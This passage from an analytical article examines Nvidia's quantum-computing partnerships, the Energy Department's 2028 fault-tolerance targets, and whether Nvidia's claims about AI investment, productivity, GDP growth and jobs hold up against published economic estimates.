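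The Helios test still shows more convincingly than the LPX tests that Nvidia's hardware can help a real quantum computer, because the errors were real and the decoder's answers affected what happened next. It doesn't show that the hardware could meet a 10-microsecond deadline, because trapped-ion computers like Helios run much more slowly than superconducting ones.

### Planned systems with IBM, Fermilab, Infleqtion and IonQ

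| Project | Quantum hardware | Nvidia technology | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPX decoding | None connected so far | Groq 3 LPX | In development |
| Quantinuum's calculation | Helios, 98 trapped ions | Grace Hopper, NVQLink | On trial |
| IBM and Fermilab platform | IBM computers, including the 120-qubit Nighthawk | DGX B200 | Planned |
| Infleqtion's machine in Boston | Sqale, neutral atoms | GB200 NVL72, NVQLink | Planned |
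| IonQ's machine in Boston | Superion 256, trapped ions | Nvidia's research centre | Planned |

Nvidia announced its plans with IBM and Fermilab, a US physics laboratory near Chicago, at the same time as TCBP-JOBS. The partners want to place Nvidia's GPU systems next to IBM's superconducting quantum computers and use them to test codes and decoders. Fermilab is contributing expertise in error correction and particle physics, and hopes to study problems such as how neutrinos interact with matter. The partners also plan to investigate how to correct errors across several linked quantum processors.

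Rojas reports that IBM also launched a similar platform in November with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chipmaker AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors. IBM's decision to work with Nvidia is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia's hardware is the best for this work.

Infleqtion and IonQ plan to install their quantum computers at Nvidia's Accelerated Quantum Research Center in Boston. According to IT之家, Infleqtion's will be the first neutral-atom machine there, and researchers will use it to study how GPUs can help with error correction and with applications that combine quantum and GPU computing.

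Ivezic (2026) writes in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion has run 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms on Sqale. The code had a distance of only two, so it could detect an error but not correct it. A two-bit repetition code has the same limitation. If the bits disagree, one has flipped, but the check doesn't show which. Researchers can discard the runs in which they detect errors, but fewer runs remain as calculations get longer. If half the runs survive a calculation of a given length, only a quarter survive one twice as long. Counts of "logical qubits" therefore mean little without the code's distance or the logical error rate.

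### The Department of Energy's 2028 target

Nvidia presents LPX decoding as a way to speed up Quantum Genesis, the quantum part of the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) sets the goal of demonstrating fault-tolerant systems in 2028 "with logical qubits numbering in the low hundreds". The department wants to use them for chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. It also plans a national facility where researchers can use several kinds of quantum computer.

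The department seems to have allowed itself some flexibility on the number of logical qubits. Its earlier request for information sought 150 to 250, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026). The competition it opened in September requires only 100. *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* (Bracken, 2026) reports that teams that reach 100 will share a $100 million pool, with up to $50 million more for reaching 150 and another $50 million for 200.

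The computers must also perform hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations, which may be harder than reaching 100 logical qubits. To have a reasonable chance of finishing 300 million operations without a logical error, a computer must average no more than about one such error per 300 million operations. In *Powering the Future of Quantum* (Gil, 2025), the head of the Genesis Mission wrote that the best machines at the time could run sequences of only thousands of operations.

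A better decoder would help with the error rate, but the machines also need many more physical qubits. With distance-17 surface codes, 100 logical qubits would take 57,700 physical ones. A 20% reduction would still leave about 46,000, and Helios has 98. Denser codes could reduce the number much more than a better decoder could. Nine blocks of the gross code would provide 108 logical qubits with only 2,592 physical ones, although a distance of 12 may not be enough for so many operations. The gross code also needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip.

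Those totals cover only storing the logical qubits. Some essential operations use specially prepared "magic states", which the computer has to produce in separate groups of qubits called factories. The modelled trapped-ion computer with 408 logical qubits had 20 factories.

Manufacturers also have to obtain the parts. Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) summarises a New Scientist article on how hard it is to make devices hundreds or thousands of times larger while relying on fragile supply chains for unusual components. Larger machines will also need more calibration, because the settings that control each qubit drift over time. IT之家 reports that Atom Computing has deployed an AI agent, built on Nvidia's open Ising models, that automates calibration and performs the tasks 15 times better, but it doesn't explain how this was measured.

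Finally, the department needs algorithms that do useful science on 100 or 200 logical qubits, and a fair way to judge them. It has named eight scientific problems for the first machines, but Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, points out that the department hasn't published benchmarks for them. A separate test laboratory, with planned funding of $45 million, is meant to compare different kinds of quantum computer on equal terms.

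Quantum computers' answers will become harder to check as the computers improve. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that researchers used 70 error-corrected logical qubits this autumn for a calculation that would take ordinary supercomputers years. No supercomputer could check the result in a reasonable time, so the researchers had to rely on the error correction itself. They can gain confidence by testing the machine on smaller problems with known answers, but a decoder that makes rare mistakes on large problems might pass those tests.

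## Does this raise US productivity and research output?

Labour productivity is the value of what people produce divided by the hours they work. If ten people in a warehouse each work eight hours and together pack 1,600 boxes, they pack 20 boxes per hour worked. If the company buys robots and six people then pack the same number in eight hours, productivity rises to about 33 boxes per hour. National statistics also deduct what a company spends on services from other companies, such as equipment rental, so the measured gain would be smaller if it rented the robots.

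Buying the robots is investment, which counts towards the economy's output in the year of purchase even if the robots are never used. Employment, the number of people with jobs, falls in this example while productivity rises. Faster computing, such as software that plans the robots' routes in a second instead of a minute, helps the warehouse pack more boxes only if the robots had been waiting for their routes.

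Nvidia's December press release is about productivity in particular. American industries need "computing infrastructure that translates investment into productivity across industries", Nvidia writes, and the company and its partners are connecting that infrastructure to "the factories, businesses and research institutions that will use it". The argument has four premises:

1. A shortage of computing limits what American industry and laboratories can do.
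2. Nvidia's platforms ease that limit.
3. Faster computing leads to more output.
4. Most of the gain stays in the United States.

Fusion research fits the argument best. One team had to wait months for a single plasma simulation, so it was clearly short of computing, and cuPlasma cut the wait to days. The companies that hope to build fusion power plants are also American. But nobody has yet reported a better fusion target as a result of the faster simulation.

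### Where computing is the bottleneck

*Powering Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares computing to electricity in the twentieth century and calls it "a foundational input to innovation". The comparison is reasonable for companies that build AI models, which buy all the chips they can get, but weaker for most other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. These firms probably need someone who can work out what to do with AI before they need more processors.

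The same is true of several of the December projects. More computing won't give a rural hospital the staff to deal with a torn artery, and 40 years of faster computers didn't enable researchers to explain when a plasma enters H-mode. Nvidia could reply that people often don't notice a bottleneck until it's gone. For example, few people would have called weeding cotton a computing problem before robots could recognise weeds.

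The second premise depends on what a customer would have used instead. An Nvidia GPU may be 30 times as fast as an old CPU system, but if a laboratory could have bought a competitor's GPU that was 25 times as fast as the old system, Nvidia's contribution is fairly small. Google mostly runs its AI models on chips it designed itself, and a single CPU can decode errors fast enough for some quantum computers.

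The AI boom has also made computing more expensive for everyone else. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other data-centre parts have risen enough to push up US inflation. AI companies are buying so many of these parts that a university department now pays more for an ordinary server.

### Hours saved and hypotheses untested

The best recent evidence on research is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

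If a scientist works 45 hours a week and now finishes the old week's work in 38, output per hour has risen by 18%. That would be an enormous gain for a whole profession. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but self-reports are still unreliable. Google also sells AI, and because Gemini runs mainly on Google's own chips, Nvidia can't take credit for all of the hours saved.

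In the survey, nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Hall (2026) likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI a lot, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

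*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, suggests a possible reason. It examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. These tasks take up much of a scientist's week, but help with them doesn't make cells in an experiment grow faster. Still, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

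A laboratory can find more useful compounds even as its backlog of untested ones grows. Suppose it can test 50 compounds a month, of which 2% work, so it finds one useful compound a month. If AI proposes 600 compounds a month instead of 60, the laboratory still tests only 50 and its backlog grows. But if AI also ranks the compounds well enough to raise the success rate to 6%, the laboratory finds three useful compounds a month with the same staff and equipment. This gain depends on the quality of the ranking, which the laboratory can only learn by testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most important question for science funders.

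Some of Nvidia's projects address this bottleneck directly. Tecan's and Medra's agents are meant to run experiments, which could reduce the growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If those systems prove reliable, they could increase research output more than another large speed-up in simulation would. cuPlasma may worsen the bottleneck at first by giving fusion researchers many more promising designs than they can afford to build.

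### Productivity in the national statistics

US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but AI probably isn't the main reason. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to changes that began before generative AI spread, and find only small effects from AI so far. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, comes to a similar view in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He believes AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The consultancy Deloitte finds that the recent gains are mostly in technology-related industries, whereas Nvidia's argument also covers farms, factories and hospitals.

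Supporters can point out that earlier technologies took a long time to show up in the statistics. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Carollo and colleagues also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and AI has improved considerably since. Nvidia's argument could therefore still be right, but the statistics don't show that the gain has already arrived.

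### Buck's $600 billion and 25%

Nvidia vice president Ian Buck made the economic case for the projects at his press briefing. He said that companies had invested $600 billion in the sector in 2026, that AI investment produced 25% of US economic growth in 2025, that data centres support more than 5.5 million American jobs, and that AI has added a million net new jobs since mid-2023. Takahashi reports the figures without sources, but most of them closely match figures in published studies.

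The $600 billion figure is plausible. In February, the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $646 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), although these companies also build outside the United States. Furman estimates that US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment is running at an annual rate of about $840 billion, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP).

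The 25% may come from the research firm MRB Partners. GlobeSt (2026) reports the firm's estimate that AI accounted for just under 40% of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or about 20% to 25% after deducting imported equipment. The 20% to 25% range looks slightly high, because it corresponds to 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of growth, which would be 16% to 20% of the 2.5% average over those quarters.

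Imports matter because GDP measures only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $3 million rack of computers from Taiwan, statisticians add $3 million to investment and subtract $3 million for imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. The work of the American electricians who install the rack adds to GDP. Ignoring imports can therefore make investment's contribution to growth look much larger than it is. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. He warned against concluding that this much growth would have vanished without the boom.

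Estimates also vary from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes calculations by three Federal Reserve economists, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) gives newer ones by the economist Menzie Chinn.

| Estimate by | Period | AI's contribution before deducting imports | After deducting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRB Partners | First three quarters of 2025 | About 0.9 percentage points | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
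| Pantheon (research firm) | First three quarters of 2025 | Not given | 0.3 points, apparently after imports |
| Federal Reserve economists | Last quarter of 2025 | About 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Menzie Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | Close to zero |

Buck's 25% is near the top of the estimates that deduct imports, but he could have quoted a much higher figure. Deloitte credits AI-driven technology investment with about half of US growth since 2025, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports another high estimate.

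Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower GDP. Statisticians subtract the imports only to cancel out equipment they have already counted as investment, and without the imports, the investment would have been lower too. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) was therefore mistaken when it reported that AI investment was holding back the US economy because imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026.

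Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much smaller GDP would be without the boom. Data centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumed that three-quarters of this went on imports. He found that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, equal to about two months of normal US growth. The effect was about 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more.

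None of these estimates measures what people do with the computers. Furman's 0.3% excludes any productivity benefit from the new data centres, so it would be the same whether agents running in them doubled law firms' output or the data centres stood idle.

### How much of the gain stays in America

The import figures seem to weaken Nvidia's fourth premise. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than the United States if AI investment fell, because they supply so much of the equipment.

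But the import figures overstate how much money leaves the country. The price of a server assembled in Taiwan includes Nvidia's profit on the chips inside, and much of that goes to American shareholders and employees. More importantly, imported equipment can raise American productivity as much as domestic equipment can. A warehouse in Georgia gets the same work from its robot wherever the processor was made. American users could keep most of the gain even if every chip were foreign, although research results spread abroad quickly and some of the companies selling the finished products, such as Tecan and Siemens, are foreign.

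Nvidia also wants to make more of the equipment in America. IT之家 reports that the company and its suppliers plan to produce up to $500 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Nvidia first announced a goal of that size in April 2025, to be reached within four years. Foxconn plans to make nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month in Houston, which would be a substantial start. 陈 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”* that Nvidia already ships more than 1,000 a month, so Houston's output would equal a little under half of current shipments.

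Nvidia (2026) writes that projected data centre investment in 2026 "could support" more than 300,000 American manufacturing jobs, and links to a Stanford University policy brief. The figure covers all US data centre investment, including investment unrelated to Nvidia. In an account of the briefing, Takahashi instead writes that the new partners provide more than 300,000 jobs.

| Company | US project | Jobs |
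|---|---|---|
| Micron | Memory chips in Idaho, New York and Virginia, over $250 billion | More than 90,000 supported |
| Texas Instruments | Seven chip factories in Texas and Utah, over $60 billion | More than 60,000 supported |
| TSMC | First three chip factories in Arizona | 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs |
| Amkor | Chip packaging in Arizona, in two phases | More than 3,500 expected |
| Corning | Three factories for optical connections | More than 3,000 expected |
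| SLB | Data centre modules and cooling in Louisiana | Nearly 1,800 now |
| Wistron | Computer assembly in Fort Worth, Texas | More than 500 so far |
| Lumentum | Optical components in North Carolina | More than 400 kept or created |

Micron and Texas Instruments account for about nine-tenths of the jobs in the table, and their totals include jobs at other companies. Texas Instruments mainly makes chips for cars and industrial machines, and would need many of these factories even without AI. The other six companies have or expect about 15,000 jobs between them. These factories are welcome locally, but they add few jobs to a manufacturing workforce of nearly 13 million. Furman also notes that national spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs.

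A new product, the DSX POD, could raise productivity in construction. It is a shipping container with the computers already installed and tested. Foxconn will build the PODs, and Nvidia expects to launch them in early 2027. Buck said customers could have them running as little as 14 days after delivery, compared with about six months for conventional construction. Moving work from the site to Houston saves part of that time, and customers must prepare the site first. To measure the effect on productivity, Nvidia would have to compare the total hours worked under each method.

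### Jobs supported, created and missing

Buck's figure of 5.5 million jobs almost certainly comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the accounting firm prepared for the industry's trade association. PwC estimates that data centres supported 5,495,100 jobs in 2024. About 1 million of these were in the industry itself. The rest were at suppliers, such as building firms and power companies, or at the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their wages.

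PwC states that its results don't represent newly created activity. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data centre, for example, PwC counts the job as "supported" by data centres, although the country has no more electricians than before. PwC also defines the industry broadly. The Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) cites an official count of 501,000 data centre workers for 2023, half of PwC's figure for that year.

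PwC's figures also show that much of the recent job growth depends on construction. The industry's own workforce grew by 300 people between 2023 and 2024, while the number of jobs it supported grew by about 781,000. Capital spending accounts for 78% of that increase, so many of those jobs will last only as long as companies keep building. The study covers all data centres, including those that host email and online shops.

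The million new jobs resemble an estimate in The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026. The magazine found about 320,000 more jobs than the previous trend would predict in industries that build and equip data centres, and about 730,000 more in AI-related professions such as software development. It acknowledges that AI didn't create all of them. If this is Buck's source, "net" is a slight exaggeration, because The Economist counts the roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to AI since mid-2023 separately. Subtracting them leaves about 800,000, before any allowance for people whom companies never hired.

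Those people are the subject of a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than lay-offs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job adverts for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

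The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic later cut back. ChatGPT was also only five months old in April 2023, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of the decline.

If AI did cause some of the gap, that would weaken Buck's claim about jobs but strengthen Nvidia's claim about productivity, since companies would be doing the same work with fewer people. Much of the harm would fall on graduates who can't find a first job. ITIF (2025), a think tank optimistic about AI, argues that technology doesn't change total employment after an adjustment period of about two years. If so, any gain or loss in total jobs would be temporary, and Nvidia would have a stronger case if it relied on output and wages.

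### Nvidia's interests in Washington

Nvidia sells the equipment that it says will make the country more productive, so it gains from the spending even if productivity does not rise. It also owns shares in some of the partners whose results it presents. It has stakes in Nokia and Skild AI, and its venture capital arm joined funding rounds in 2025 for Emerald AI, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Quantinuum. These partners have a reason to describe Nvidia's contribution generously, although Nvidia may have used its technical knowledge to pick promising companies.

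Nvidia also depends on federal policy. Cato, a free-market think tank, says AI equipment has entered the country almost free of tariffs since President Trump exempted it in mid-2025. Ending the exemption would make Nvidia's imported systems more expensive. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 for a moratorium on AI data centres. Figures on jobs and growth would help a company argue for keeping the exemption and against the bill.

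President Trump is an ally of Nvidia. *Trump tells Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI is 'bigger than the internet'* (Chen, 2026) describes a September event where Trump joined Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, on stage by phone and put data centre construction at the centre of his economic agenda. Huang resigned on 12 November during a controversy over his private life and returned 11 days later with Trump's support. He missed the Washington keynote on 1 December because members of Congress were questioning him in private. Buck spoke in his place and used the administration's term "super intelligence" several times. *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (AFP, 2026) reports that Huang appeared at the conference the next day.

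These interests help explain why Buck cited figures on investment and jobs, which are already large, when the press release is about productivity, where the measured effect is still small. They don't make his figures wrong, and his growth figure holds up fairly well.

### Public laboratories and one supplier

The national laboratories benefit a lot from working with Nvidia. AI customers pay most of the cost of developing new GPUs, so physicists can use chips that the scientific market alone could never have financed. Nvidia's engineers also help laboratory staff adapt their programs, which takes years and rarely leads to a scientific paper. The company's $1 billion commitment should bring more of this help. A plasma physicist at Princeton may reasonably care more about getting results this year than about who made the processor.

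The laboratories could find it hard to switch from Nvidia to another supplier. Nvidia already has a part in all 14 second-phase Genesis projects, and software written for its CUDA platform doesn't run on a competitor's GPU until programmers convert it. If most of a laboratory's programs need Nvidia chips, other manufacturers will struggle to win the contract for its next supercomputer, and Nvidia will have less reason to keep its prices down. Nvidia could also drop features that scientists need and AI companies don't, such as fast high-precision arithmetic.

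The Department of Energy has so far avoided depending completely on Nvidia. Its supercomputers Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, use AMD chips. Livermore is helping to develop cuPlasma, but the library is built for Nvidia's chips and won't run on El Capitan without conversion.

Laboratory programmers already have a partial solution. Livermore's RAJA and Sandia National Laboratories' Kokkos are tools that let scientists write a program once and run it on several manufacturers' chips. Using them takes extra work and can make the software somewhat slower. The department could require any simulation software it pays for through Genesis to also run on at least one competitor's chips.
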